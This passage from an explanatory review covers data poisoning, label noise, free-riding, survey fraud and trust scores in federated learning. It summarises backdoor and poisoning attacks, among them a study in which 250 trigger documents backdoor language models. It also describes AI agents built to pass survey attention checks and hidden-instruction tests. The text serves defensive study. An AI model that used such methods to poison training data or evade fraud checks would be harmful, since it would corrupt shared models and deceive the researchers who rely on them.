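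| 20% | 25.4 | 2.41 | 9.81 |
| 30% | 49.5 | 40.3 | 19.9 |
| 40% | 69.2 | 45.4 | 39 |
| 50% | 69.2 | 42 | 43.4 |

When 40% of participants were malicious, the model no longer recognised any dogs. Its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, partly because dogs make up just a tenth of the test images. When 10% were malicious, recall for all classes other than the source and target changed by at most 0.34 points in total.

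The damage grew unevenly as the share of malicious contributors rose. The trousers class lost about 2 points when 20% of contributors were malicious and 40 points when 30% were. The attacker also could not easily predict which labels would be best to flip. The unpoisoned model mistook dogs for cats 200 times and aeroplanes for birds only 16 times, yet relabelling aeroplanes as birds usually did more harm than relabelling dogs as cats.

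When the malicious participants took part mattered as much as how many there were. If they took part only in the first 75 rounds, the model recovered quickly after they left and usually ended as good as an unpoisoned one, although some CIFAR-10 runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds. If they took part only from round 75 on, recall fluctuated with how many of them the server happened to choose. With five malicious participants out of 50, about 58% of rounds include none, and in the remaining rounds each malicious participant chosen has a fifth of the weight.

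The last round was especially important. Final recall of the source class averaged 12.08 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24.46 points lower on Fashion-MNIST when that round included at least one malicious participant than when it included none. When coats were labelled as shirts, recall was 51.5% with a malicious participant in the last round and 89.6% without one. An operator should therefore not automatically publish the model from the last round.

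Tolpegin and colleagues also made malicious participants more available than honest ones, which an attacker could do by leaving phones plugged in all day. When at least 10% of participants were malicious, this increased the loss of recall to more than 20 points. Greater availability is a particular concern for referral schemes like SocFedCS, which favours contacts whose phones are fast and cheap to use. An attacker with a good phone on a charger would take part in far more rounds than under random selection.

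Poisoning probably did less damage in this experiment than it would in a project that recruits through social networks. The researchers chose the malicious participants at random and gave everyone similar data, so honest participants always held plenty of correctly labelled dog images. If friends who measure the same few streets submit poisoned examples, there may be far fewer honest examples to contradict them.

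### Poison made by image generators

Flipped labels tend to produce updates that stand out from those of honest contributors, and Tolpegin and colleagues built a detector based on that difference. In recent attacks, attackers try to remove the difference by training on generated images.

*PCDM* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Each malicious client uses it to make degraded versions of its own images, then trains on these as instructed, with the correct labels. The degraded images keep enough of their subject for the client's update to look ordinary, but the shared model learns blurred features from them. The attack is untargeted, so the researchers measure its success by overall accuracy. They simulated 100 clients, and the server chose 20 of them in each of 200 rounds. The figures below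 are percentages for evenly mixed data.

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | 30% of clients flip labels | 30% of clients use generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7 | 98.1 | 97.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.0 | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.3 | 72.9 | 71.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.7 | 46.7 | 37.3 |

On the three easier datasets, the generated images lowered accuracy by only about one point more than flipped labels did. The difference is large only on CIFAR-100, and it shrinks to 0.9 points when 5% of the clients are malicious. An earlier generator by some of the same researchers did slightly more damage in a few settings. The main advance is that the new images are harder to detect, since the methods that Sun and colleagues tested worked well against flipped labels but poorly against these images.

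In *PoiCGAN*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to a targeted attack on industrial product inspection. Their generator produces images that resemble the source class and gives them the target label, which amounts to label flipping with synthetic images. They tested the attack on photographs of steel surfaces, power-line parts and textured materials. On average, it succeeded 83.97% more often than the earlier attacks they compared it with, including Tolpegin and colleagues' label flipping. Accuracy on the main task fell by less than 8.87%.

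In the basic setting, the attacker is very strong, with 8 of the 20 clients training only on poisoned images from round 50 onwards. The test sets are also small. The power-line set has 146 images, with only 20 in one of its four classes, so if an attack tries to get that class mislabelled, a single image changes the success rate by five percentage points.

Both studies concern ordinary federated learning, and their attacks require someone who can train an image generator. Sun and colleagues needed about three and a half minutes on a data-centre graphics processor to prepare 3,000 small colour images. Somebody who has persuaded friends to sabotage the air-quality project could instead ask them to flip labels by pressing the wrong button. Generated images would be worth the effort only if the server inspected the updates closely enough to detect flipped labels.

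### Why false data usually do less harm than false updates

An attacker who forges an update can put any numbers in it, but one who poisons only the data is limited to updates that the training software can compute from that data. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this limit with the function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its slope with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, so no training data can produce a slope of 50.

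In the example with ten contributors, one phone trained on flipped labels and produced a change of −0.40, but the shared parameter still rose by 0.14. If the same contributor had instead forged an update of −5.8, the average would be −0.40, the same as if all ten phones had trained on flipped labels. Under plain averaging, a single forged update can wreck the model if it is large enough, although a value like −5.8 is easy to spot among values of 0.20.

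Model poisoning requires control of the training software on a large scale. Shejwalkar and colleagues write that an attacker would have to buy phones at about 25 dollars each and break their protections, or rent a network of infected phones, then evade security scans and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app. Data poisoning requires none of these steps. Tolpegin and colleagues add that an attacker who flips labels doesn't need to know what kind of model the project is training.

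The attacker can also poison the data of an honest contributor. Jonas might get a message, apparently from Mina, saying that the latest version of the app has swapped its "clean" and "unhealthy" buttons. Or malware might replace the photographs on his phone without touching the training app. In both cases the app works correctly but trains on bad data. Social recruitment could make the false message more effective, because people are more likely to follow instructions from a friend.

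### When neighbours spread the damage

The closest experiment on social ties concerns model poisoning. Arazzi, Nocera and colleagues (2023), in *Turning Privacy-preserving Mechanisms against Federated Learning*, attacked a recommender system that predicts how users will rate products or films. Each user is a client, and trust links connect them. The system uses these links to improve its predictions and hide people's ratings, not to recruit clients. Before training, each client borrows some items from its neighbours, guesses ratings for them, and mixes them with its own.

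This borrowing gives an attacker a second way to damage the model. The malicious clients craft numerical descriptions of items to make the model as wrong as possible. Their neighbours borrow those items in the next round, train on them and unknowingly send in damaged updates. By the end of training, many more clients are sending damaged updates than the attacker controls.

The experiments used data from two shopping sites, Ciao and Epinions, and from the film site FilmTrust. With 30% of clients malicious, the system's performance fell by 39% to 76%, depending on the dataset and the measure of error, even with defences in place. An established model-poisoning attack on a version of the system without the borrowed items reduced performance by at most 10.2%. When the attackers supplied random noise instead of crafted items, performance hardly changed, so careless data would probably not spread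 in the same way.

Arazzi and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made the system predict false ratings for one chosen user on ten items. It worked for 80% of the items on FilmTrust and all of them on the other two sites. Without an attack, 20% to 30% of the predictions matched what the attacker wanted by chance. Predictions for other items remained as accurate as before.

The damage grew only slowly as the malicious share rose from 10% to 50%, which suggests that much of it came through the neighbours. But even 10% of the Epinions users is about 1,800 accounts, and the experiment does not show whether a handful would be enough. The result applies to designs in which friends exchange material before anything reaches the server. In a plain referral scheme, Jonas uploads directly to the server, so his bad update can reach other people's phones only through the shared model.

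### How many bad contributors are realistic?

Most of these experiments assume that at least 5% of clients are malicious, and some assume 40%. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider these figures unrealistic for large systems. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to compromise 250 million phones to control 25% of them. They argue that experiments should assume at most 0.1% of clients are malicious for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which is harder to carry out on many devices.

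Untargeted data poisoning had little effect in the paper's simulations when so few clients were malicious, even under plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% when one of the 1,000 clients (0.1%) was malicious. That attacker trained on 50,000 mislabelled images, while an honest client had about 50. For handwritten characters, the paper is inconsistent, reporting an accuracy loss of 2 points in one place and about 5 in another.

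The main protection is the random selection of clients. In the handwriting simulation, the server chose 50 of 34,000 clients in each round. If 34 of the 34,000 are malicious, about 95% of rounds include none of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that limiting the size of each client's dataset was a highly effective defence. In the example with ten contributors, a limit of 200 examples would cut the weight of the person who claims 1,100 from 55% to about 18%, and the parameter would rise by 0.09 instead of falling by 0.13.

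However, their measure of damage is lenient, because they compare the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round with and without the attack. Tolpegin and colleagues found that much of the harm depends on who takes part in the last few rounds, so comparing best rounds can miss that harm. An operator benefits from the best round only if they have reliable test data to identify it.

The paper also covers only untargeted attacks. According to its appendix, simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences. A factory owner who cares about one street would choose a targeted attack, so the reassuring results do not apply to the air-quality project's main concern.

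The ceilings are too low for a small project. One bad contributor among forty is 2.5%, already 25 times the ceiling for data poisoning, and that contributor takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues find that systems with up to 100 clients are highly robust to data poisoning, but they assume the clients are banks or hospitals that are bound by contract and run professionally maintained software. A project that grows through friends is similarly small, but its members are as unvetted as the users of a phone app.

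Open referral weakens other assumptions too. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator has already dealt with fake accounts (Sybils), but a referral scheme admits people the operator cannot check directly. They base their ceiling for model poisoning on the cost of breaking into phones, but a recommended attacker can use their own phones. Recruits are also not independent of each other, since an attacker who gets in can recommend accomplices, and a false rumour about the app's buttons can mislead a whole circle of friends.

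Size still supports Shejwalkar and colleagues' argument. If the keyboard app accepted referrals, an attacker would need a million recruits to reach 0.1% of contributors. In the air-quality project, however, eight accomplices would make up 20%, the lower end of the range that Shejwalkar and colleagues criticise. One determined person with many friends could conceivably recruit eight, though that would be unusual. No one knows how often this would happen, so a small project should test its defences against one, three and eight bad contributors instead of relying on a percentage from a system with a billion users.

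### When a fixed number is enough

The success of a backdoor attack may depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on centrally collected text that included poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 of these documents, every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but the attack failed with 100.

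The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

A likely explanation is that clean text does not contain the trigger, so adding more of it supplies few examples that push against the backdoor. This reasoning should also apply to federated learning, because it does not depend on where the data are. It does not apply to ordinary label flipping, because every additional honest reading from Harbour Street reduces the fraction $q$.

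The number 250 does not apply here, because it comes from tests of particular triggers in large language models, while an air-quality classifier is far smaller and learns from photographs and sensor readings. Souly and colleagues also found that the attack needed more poisoned examples when a batch contained many of them, and suggest that the model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. In federated learning, a phone delivers all its poisoned examples together in one averaged update, which should make each of them less effective, but it can deliver them again in every round.

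In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, much as the image models of Tolpegin and colleagues recovered once the attackers had left. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted early in training survives the later stages that prepare a language model for release.

Suppose the air-quality project responds to Jonas's poisoning by recruiting 400 more honest contributors. His weight in each round falls from 1/40 to 1/440, which makes his influence eleven times weaker. If he is flipping labels, the newcomers' readings also correct the model. If he is planting the sticker backdoor, their readings do hardly anything to counteract it, so its effect could still add up over enough rounds.

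## Poor data without an attacker, and fraud among recruited contributors

A contributor can damage the model without meaning to. Friends who help because Mina asked may have the wrong equipment or give the task little attention, and those who join for the money may do as little as they can. *A Systematic Literature Review on Federated Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that people with large, good datasets often gain no more from taking part than from training alone, while people with little data are more eager to join.

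### How a willing friend sends bad readings

In the air-quality project, help from friends could go wrong in at least five ways:

| Problem | Example | Would friends share the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable sensor | A cheap sensor reads too low on cold mornings | Yes, if they bought the same model |
| Misunderstood task | Jonas records indoors because Mina's message left out the word "outside" | Yes, if they got the same message |
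| Careless labels | Someone taps a button without looking at the sensor | Only if they all tap the same button |
| Stale or copied data | Someone submits last month's readings, or a flatmate's | Yes, since a copy repeats every error in the original |
| Invented data | Someone makes up 100 readings on the sofa to collect the payment | Partly, since people may invent similar values |

The app could block some poor data before training, for instance by rejecting readings with old timestamps, but it cannot detect that a sensor reads low.

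### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Suppose careless contributors mislabel 30% of the unhealthy readings, half of those as moderate and half as clean. If the model can't distinguish the mislabeled readings from the others, its probabilities will match the proportions of the labels, as they do with flipped labels. For unhealthy air, it will give "unhealthy" a probability of 0.70 and each of the other classes 0.15, so its prediction will be less confident but still correct. Because the errors split evenly between two classes, "unhealthy" would remain the most common label until two thirds of these readings were mislabeled.

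Errors cancel like this only when there are enough readings. If a street has five readings, each with a 30% chance of being wrong, three or more are wrong about 16% of the time. With 101 readings, the majority is almost never wrong.

Suppose the ten people who joined through friends all own the sensor that reads low in the cold. If nobody else measures Harbour Street in winter, unhealthy air there may always be labelled "clean", and the model will learn to repeat that error with high confidence.

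Shared errors also survive when the server averages the updates. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the error that one client's wrong labels add to a parameter, and $\rho$ the correlation between any two clients' errors. The average error over $m$ clients then has standard deviation

$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{1 + (m-1)\rho}{m}}$$

With $\sigma = 0.10$, ten unrelated contributors bring the error down to 0.032. Ten friends whose errors correlate at 0.5 bring it down only to 0.074, and adding more friends can't bring it below 0.071. Those ten friends reduce the error less than two unrelated contributors would. Extra rounds don't help either, because each phone trains on the same wrong labels every time.

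*A Second Opinion for Every Label* directly tests shared errors in ordinary federated learning. The researchers divided CIFAR-10 among 20 clients and made 40% of the labels wrong. In one version each client confused different classes, and in the other all clients drew on the same list of confusions. In the first version, models repeated 4.7% of the wrong labels they had not trained on, compared with 11.2% in the second. However, a model whose only protection was a noise-resistant loss function lost only 2.05 percentage points of accuracy.

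That small loss is reassuring, but 60% of each client's labels were still correct. On Harbour Street in winter, correct labels may not be in the majority.

### What wrong labels cost

High error rates occur in practice. *FNBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 18 training methods, used a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by paid online workers. In this version, the worst available, 40.2% of the labels were wrong. The comparison also used a million clothing photographs labelled from the text of shopping websites, with about 39.5% of the labels wrong.

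For their main experiments, they added errors to clean data. They simulated 100 clients, with ten active in each of 120 rounds, and raised the share of wrong labels steadily from zero on the first client to 40% or 80% on the last, for an average of about 20% or 40%. The table gives CIFAR-10 scores as F1, a percentage that combines the share of a class's images that the model finds with the share of times it is right when it names that class.

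| Method | Mildly uneven data, 20% wrong | Mildly uneven data, 40% wrong | More uneven data, 20% wrong | More uneven data, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 73.4 | 54.2 | 62.7 | 44.5 |
| Median of the clients' parameters | 70.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 | 47.5 |
| Krum (keeps only the most typical client's model) | 34.1 | 25.8 | 27.6 | 19.6 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy (noise-resistant measure of error) | 72.7 | 67.7 | 60.3 | 53.2 |
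| FedNoRo (treats noisy clients separately) | 73.3 | 67.0 | 71.3 | 57.3 |
| FedELC (also corrects labels) | 74.8 | 67.1 | 71.6 | 57.7 |

With mildly uneven data, no remedy beats plain averaging by more than 1.4 points when 20% of labels are wrong, but the best one beats it by more than 13 points when 40% are wrong. Krum does badly throughout because it discards what the other clients have learned, and most clients here are honest and have some useful data.

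In the table, the wrong labels are spread over all the other classes. Jiang and colleagues also tried a fixed confusion, in which all mislabeled examples of a class get the same wrong label. With 20% of labels wrong and mildly uneven data, plain averaging scored higher with the fixed confusion (76.8) than with scattered errors (73.4). When each client held only a few classes, it scored lower with the fixed confusion (54.3) than with scattered errors (60.1). Contributors who each measure only a few streets are closer to the second case.

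*Local K-Similarity Constraint for Federated Learning with Label Noise* (2025) reports a similar drop in accuracy for federated averaging on CIFAR-10, from 70.21% to 41.87% as the noise increased. All but one of the methods in that comparison lost more accuracy.

### Finding noisy clients or noisy labels

*FedRG* (2026) divides the remedies into those that rate clients and those that rate individual examples. FedNoRo rates clients, sorting them into clean and noisy groups by their errors on each class. It then trains the noisy clients partly on another model's predictions instead of relying only on their labels. *FedSIR* (2026) relabels the examples of noisy clients, using the internal features that the model computes for each class on apparently clean clients as a reference.

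Many of these methods assume that the model makes small errors on correct labels and large ones on wrong labels. *FedRG* calls this unreliable because networks eventually memorise wrong labels, and the error on them shrinks. A correctly labelled but difficult example, such as a hazy sunset over a clean street, can keep a large error, so these methods discard it.

*A Second Opinion for Every Label* avoids this problem with two models, each trained on half of every client's data, that judge the half they have not seen. The phone then adjusts the judgement for its owner's habits. Let $p_c$ be the probability that the second model gives to class $c$, and $T(j \mid c)$ the share of readings truly in class $c$ that this contributor labels $j$. If all classes are equally common, the trust in label $j$ is

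$$\frac{p_j\, T(j \mid j)}{\sum_c p_c\, T(j \mid c)}$$

Suppose the second model gives a photograph probabilities of 0.3 for clean, 0.6 for moderate and 0.1 for unhealthy, and the contributor has labelled it "clean". Jonas labels 90% of clean readings correctly but also labels 40% of moderate ones clean, so the trust in his label is 0.27/0.51, or 0.53. Chloe also labels 90% of clean readings correctly but labels only 2% of moderate ones clean, so the trust in the same label from her is 0.96. Neither ever labels unhealthy air clean. The phone estimates these rates from the pattern of disagreements between the contributor's labels and the second model.

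With 40% of labels wrong, this method reached 87.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 72.8% for federated averaging. With labels from paid workers, it reached 83.5%, compared with 69.1%. Much of the gain came from better initial training and a noise-resistant measure of error, since the same set-up without trust weights reached 82.1% in the first test. Replacing doubtful labels instead of giving them less weight lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, because the method then had to guess the right label.

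The method could suit the air-quality project, since it still separated right from wrong labels well with 100 clients, the smallest of which held 116 images. But the phone calculates its own weights, so a contributor who controls the software can report full trust in every label. The second model also learns from half of each friend's data, so it may repeat an error that the friends share. The project could instead judge the labels from each circle of friends with a model trained only on data from outside that circle, but this would work only if others had measured similar streets.

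### Updates with no training behind them

A free-rider has no labels to correct, and the simplest kind returns the model unchanged, which is an update of zero. If honest training raises a parameter by 0.20 and ten of the forty phones send zeros, the parameter rises by 0.15. The zeros slow learning without changing its direction, whereas ten phones with the same wrong labels can move the parameter the other way.

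The server can easily spot an update of zero. A free-rider is harder to spot if they subtract the previous round's model from the current one and send back the difference. If a parameter has just gone from 2.00 to 2.05, the free-rider sends +0.05. This does little damage while honest updates keep moving the model in the same direction, because it repeats the change they just made. But the project pays for readings that don't exist, and the model learns nothing about the free-rider's streets.

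Some participants free-ride without knowing it. According to notes of a 2022 meeting published by TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, LinkedIn was mainly concerned about organisations that had too little data or data that was useless for training. Comparing each participant with the majority could reveal such organisations if there were only a few, but participants who sent garbage data would be harder to recognise as anomalies.

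### Fraud in surveys that spread through social media

Researchers who recruit people online have measured fraud far more often than federated learning researchers have. The online recruits answered questions rather than training models, but many joined for a small payment through a link someone had passed on.

*Threats of Bots and Other Bad Actors to Data Quality* (Pozzar, Hammer and colleagues, 2020) describes a survey of ovarian cancer patients that offered a $15 gift card. The researchers posted one tweet and put the link on their Facebook and Twitter pages. In less than seven hours they received 271 completed surveys. They classified 256 (94.5%) as fraudulent, 15 as suspicious and none as legitimate.

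Three team members checked the responses for identical sentences from different respondents, completion times under five minutes, time zones outside the United States, and answers to questions visible to software but hidden from people. Only 44 respondents answered a hidden question, and everyone had passed a test meant to exclude bots, so most of the fraud probably came from people. The five-minute rule may have flagged some genuine patients who hurried, but hundreds of patients recently diagnosed with a rare disease were unlikely to respond overnight.

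The team started again with a new link, which it shared only in private Facebook groups and targeted advertisements. Months later, someone who had seen an advertisement shared it publicly, and three fraudulent surveys arrived in quick succession.

*Managing Sophisticated Fraud in Online Research* (Mozaffarian, Norris and Kenney, 2025) describes a similar case. The researchers studied children's exposure to advertising on phones and tablets and paid parents up to $70. They judged 89.2% of the 3,561 responses to their eligibility form fraudulent, mainly because of impossible postcodes, shared internet addresses and clusters of more than 25 responses from one location. After they switched to paper flyers in childcare centres and other local places, they received fewer responses, but these included 147 of the study's 228 eligible ones. One of the later waves of fraud began when a childcare worker,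 trying to help, posted about the study on a public social media page. Mina could cause the same problem for the air-quality project with one well-meant public post.

Recruiting through professional networks gave only partial protection against fraud. *Exploring Methods to Mitigate Fraud in Web-Based Surveys* (Ennis, Renner and colleagues, 2025) describes four surveys in Australia and Canada, some of which recruited clinicians through professional organisations. The teams removed between 16% and 45% of respondents. One team checked names and postcodes against the public register of health practitioners. Few projects that recruit ordinary phone owners could do this.

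### Fraud in samples built by referral

The closest parallel to referral in federated learning is respondent-driven sampling, in which each participant invites a few acquaintances, who then invite others. Karuchit, Thiengtham and colleagues (2024), in *A Web-Based, Respondent-Driven Sampling Survey Among Men Who Have Sex With Men*, ran such a survey across Thailand. Each participant received $9.40 for the interview and three single-use codes to give to friends, plus $1.60 for each friend who completed the interview.

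They found 318 fraudulent enrolments, or about 15%. One or more people had rented phone numbers from strangers for $0.60 to $1.60 each and used them to receive the confirmation codes. A person who enrolled under one number received three more invitations and could use them to enrol again under other numbers.

Little in the answers pointed to fraud. The researchers looked for people who gave the same answer to nine questions in a row and found only one, who was among the fraudsters. The team discovered the scheme because the same person seemed to keep phoning about payments for different participants. When staff rang the registered numbers, the owners said they had never taken part. The team cancelled the linked invitations and began paying new recruits after three days instead of three minutes. They saw no further signs of fraud, although better-hidden fraud could have continued.

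Other referral studies had the same problem on a smaller scale. Sosenko and Bramley (2022), in *Smartphone-based Respondent Driven Sampling (RDS)*, describe participants who use an invitation meant for a contact and pose as that contact. *Identifying the Most Effective Recruitment Strategy Using Financial Reimbursements* mentions an earlier study in which participants invented email addresses to be paid for more referrals. In both cases, these referrals recorded social ties that did not exist.

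Most of Pozzar and colleagues' respondents were probably strangers who had found a public link, so the 94.5% fraud rate in that study is a poor guide to fraud among real friends. The Thai figure of 15% is more relevant, but it comes from a single survey and counts only the fraud that staff noticed. *Imposters, Bots, and Other Threats to Data Integrity in Online Research* (Strickland, Ferketich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 90 articles and found estimates from about 1% to 99%, so no single rate would be a sensible default for a new project.

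### AI agents that answer for people

Language models have made it easier to invent data. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that keeps to an assigned age, income and education and remembers its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that monitors its members over time. One of them works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it.

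In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) surveyed between 76 and 205 respondents on each of seven platforms and applied five tests for AI agents, including checks of typing patterns and hidden instructions that only software would read. The share who failed at least one test ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that uses Amazon's Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of 211 people who took the survey in person. People who pasted text or looked up answers could also fail, so the figures do not count only AI agents.

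Commercial AI agents given an improved version of Westwood's instructions failed every time when they worked alone, but one passed in a third of runs with a person's help. The only agent that escaped detection on its own had a designer who knew the tests in advance, and each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid $1. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study with lower figures. Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses were flagged on 12 services, and about 16% of 400 on Mechanical Turk. Both studies suggest that the problem depends heavily on how well a platform checks its members.

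Genuine participants also use AI for part of the work. In a pilot study with Prolific participants, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* found that 45% copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that asking people whether they had used AI was surprisingly effective.

In the air-quality project, a friend without a sensor could ask a chatbot to label 100 photographs of the sky. If ten friends use the same chatbot, their labels will share its mistakes, which will not cancel out when their contributions are combined.

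### What carries over to federated learning

The survey teams caught fraud partly by reading answers, and a federated server has no answers to read. It can still use clues about enrolment and contact:

| Clue in a survey | Could a federated project use it? |
|---|---|
| Identical or nonsensical answers | Not on the server, though the app could compare readings on each phone |
| Very fast completion | Partly, since a fast upload may just mean a fast phone |
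| A sudden rush of new participants | Yes |
| Recruiter and recruit on the same internet address | Yes, though flatmates also share one |
| A phone call to the participant | Yes, if the project keeps contact details |

Strickland and colleagues rate checks of personal details among the most effective methods and think checking internet addresses and using bot tests is no longer enough. Calling Jonas would reveal a rented phone number but not a sensor that reads low.

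Contributors who can see each other's work can correct some errors themselves. In 2011 the US defence research agency DARPA offered $50,000 for reassembling five shredded documents, and a team from the University of California, San Diego, put the pieces online for volunteers to arrange. *Error and Attack Tolerance of Collective Problem Solving* (Stefanovitch et al., 2014), an analysis of the records, reports that volunteers generally repaired honest mistakes, but that a very small number of saboteurs pulled correct sections apart and many volunteers lost interest. In federated learning, Chloe can't see that Jonas has mislabelled Harbour Street, so she can't correct even an honest mistake.

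Removing bad data afterwards is also harder in federated learning. Karuchit and colleagues could delete 318 records and analyse the rest. If the air-quality project learns in round 40 that Jonas invented his readings, it can't simply subtract them, because every later update started from a model that his readings had already changed. To be sure of removing their influence, the project would have to return to a model saved before he joined and train again without him.

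## Trust scores, stolen accounts and fake accounts

Because it is hard to remove a bad contributor's influence afterwards, several designs try to judge people before using their updates. They use a trust score, a number for how far one participant trusts another. The score in SocFedCS depends only on how often two devices communicate. Wang and colleagues propose a score that also depends on how well those contacts went and what mutual friends think.

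### How to calculate a trust score

Direct trust comes from the history between two people. Suppose user $n$ has had $K^P$ good contacts and $K^N$ bad ones with user $m$. The contacts might be shared photos or online games, and user $n$ rates each one as good or bad. Direct trust is then

$$e_{n,m} = \max\left\{\frac{\sum_{b=1}^{K^P} \Gamma_b - \nu \sum_{b=1}^{K^N} \Gamma_b}{K^P + K^N},\ 0\right\}, \qquad \Gamma_b = \exp(-\xi (t - t_b))$$

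The weight $\Gamma_b$ starts at 1 at time $t_b$, when contact $b$ takes place, and fades at a rate set by $\xi$. The penalty $\nu$ is the number of good contacts needed to make up for a bad one. If Mina has recently had eight good contacts and two bad ones with Jonas, and $\nu$ is 1.5, her direct trust in him is (8 − 3)/10, or 0.5.

Indirect trust comes from mutual friends. Wang and colleagues take the shortest path between two people that avoids their direct tie, and multiply the direct trust values along it:

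$$\tau_{n,m} = \prod_{(l,k)\, \in\, \text{path}} e_{l,k}$$

They allow only paths through a single mutual friend, and average the results if there are several. If Mina's trust in Chloe is 0.9 and Chloe's trust in Jonas is 0.8, the product is 0.72. The full score is a weighted sum:

$$\alpha_{n,m} = \omega\, e_{n,m} + (1 - \omega)\, \tau_{n,m}$$

In the experiments $\omega$ is 0.8, so Mina's trust in Jonas is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.72, or 0.544. This is below the threshold of 0.7, so Mina would add noise to her update before sending it to Jonas, who combines it with other updates. The score therefore protects Mina's privacy from Jonas, but it was not designed to protect the model from his data.

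With these settings, mutual friends cannot get a stranger past the threshold, because indirect trust adds at most 0.2. Direct contact can do so far too easily, since one good contact a moment ago gives a direct trust of 1 and a score of at least 0.8. An old friend may score much lower, because the formula fades old contacts in the numerator but counts them in full in the denominator. For example, ninety good contacts whose weight has faded to 0.1 and ten from this week give a direct trust of only 0.19. A designer could fix both problems by dividing by the sum of the faded weights and requiring a minimum number of contacts.

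Wang and colleagues tested the formula on a Facebook network of 4,039 people and over 88,000 ties, not on real conversations. The data did not include the strength of the ties, so they generated trust values at random. They also left poisoning out of scope.

Another problem with multiplying scores along a path is that the formula uses one number for two kinds of trust. Mina may trust Chloe as a friend without trusting her judgement of other people. In the Kolkata referral experiment, how well people judged others varied with ability. *Social Metaverse* (Wang, Su and Yan, 2023) describes the same kind of score and justifies it by saying that trust can be transferable.

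### Trust that runs one way

Peer-to-peer training makes it especially important who trusts whom, because no server stands between the participants. In the method by He and colleagues, trusting someone means being willing to send them a model. Their algorithm, Online Push-Sum, repeats three steps:

1. Each participant updates its model on a new example.
2. It splits the model between itself and the people it trusts, in shares that add up to one.
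3. It adds up the shares it has received and divides by their total weight.

Suppose a parameter stands at 2.00 on Mina's phone and 2.60 on Jonas's, and each phone starts with a weight of 1. Mina keeps half of hers and sends half to Chloe, while Jonas keeps half and sends half to Mina. Mina's new value is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 2.00 + 0.5 \times 2.60}{0.5 + 0.5} = 2.30$$

The sender chooses the size of the share. If Jonas sends Mina everything, her value becomes 2.40. If he breaks the rules by claiming a weight of 10, it becomes 2.57. Under the algorithm, Mina can decide who gets her model, but she cannot refuse Jonas's model or reduce its weight.

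He and colleagues prove a limit on the algorithm's regret, which is the total error of all participants minus the total error of the single model that would have served them best:

$$\mathcal{R}_T = \mathbb{E} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( f_{i,t}(x_t^{(i)}) - f_{i,t}(x^*) \right)$$

Here $x_t^{(i)}$ is participant $i$'s model in round $t$, $f_{i,t}$ is the error on that round's example, and $x^*$ is the best single model. For a fixed number of participants, the regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$. The upper bound on the average regret per example therefore falls to a tenth after a hundred times as many rounds.

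The proof requires a chain of trust from every participant to every other, shares that add up to one, and limits on the size and randomness of the training steps. It also requires a convex error function, where any local minimum is also a global minimum. Neural networks generally don't have convex error functions. The proof also assumes that everyone follows the algorithm. The "adversarial component" in the analysis refers to differences in the data that may follow any pattern, such as users' locations, and not to people who want to do harm.

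Flipped labels can satisfy all of these conditions. If Jonas labels unhealthy air as clean, his false examples count towards the total error, and $x^*$ is the model that best fits everyone's labels, including his. The proof then guarantees progress towards a partly poisoned model. Since a chain of trust connects everyone, Jonas's influence eventually reaches people who have never heard of him.

A receiver can instead test the people it listens to. In *Learned Neighbor Trust for Collaborative Deployment in Model-Agnostic Decentralized Learning* (Lanier, Ge and colleagues, 2026), each participant sends its neighbours some examples without the labels. It learns how much weight to give each neighbour from how well their predictions match its own labels and from other measures, such as how similar their data seem to be. In a simulation with 50 participants and the CIFAR-10 photographs, combining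 neighbours' predictions in this way gave 86.5% accuracy, compared with 79.5% for the best rival method that exchanged only predictions.

This score measures skill instead of friendliness, which makes it more relevant to training a model. But Mina has no sensor, so she still has no labels to test anyone with, and a neighbour with a backdoored model would pass the test. Lanier and colleagues leave resistance to attackers for later work.

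### What a thief inherits

Someone who steals Jonas's account also takes over his trust scores. Suppose Mina has had thirty good recent contacts with Jonas and no bad ones. With Chloe's indirect trust still at 0.72, his score is 0.944, and it hasn't changed a minute after the theft. Chloe's opinion still counts in the thief's favour because she doesn't know about the theft either.

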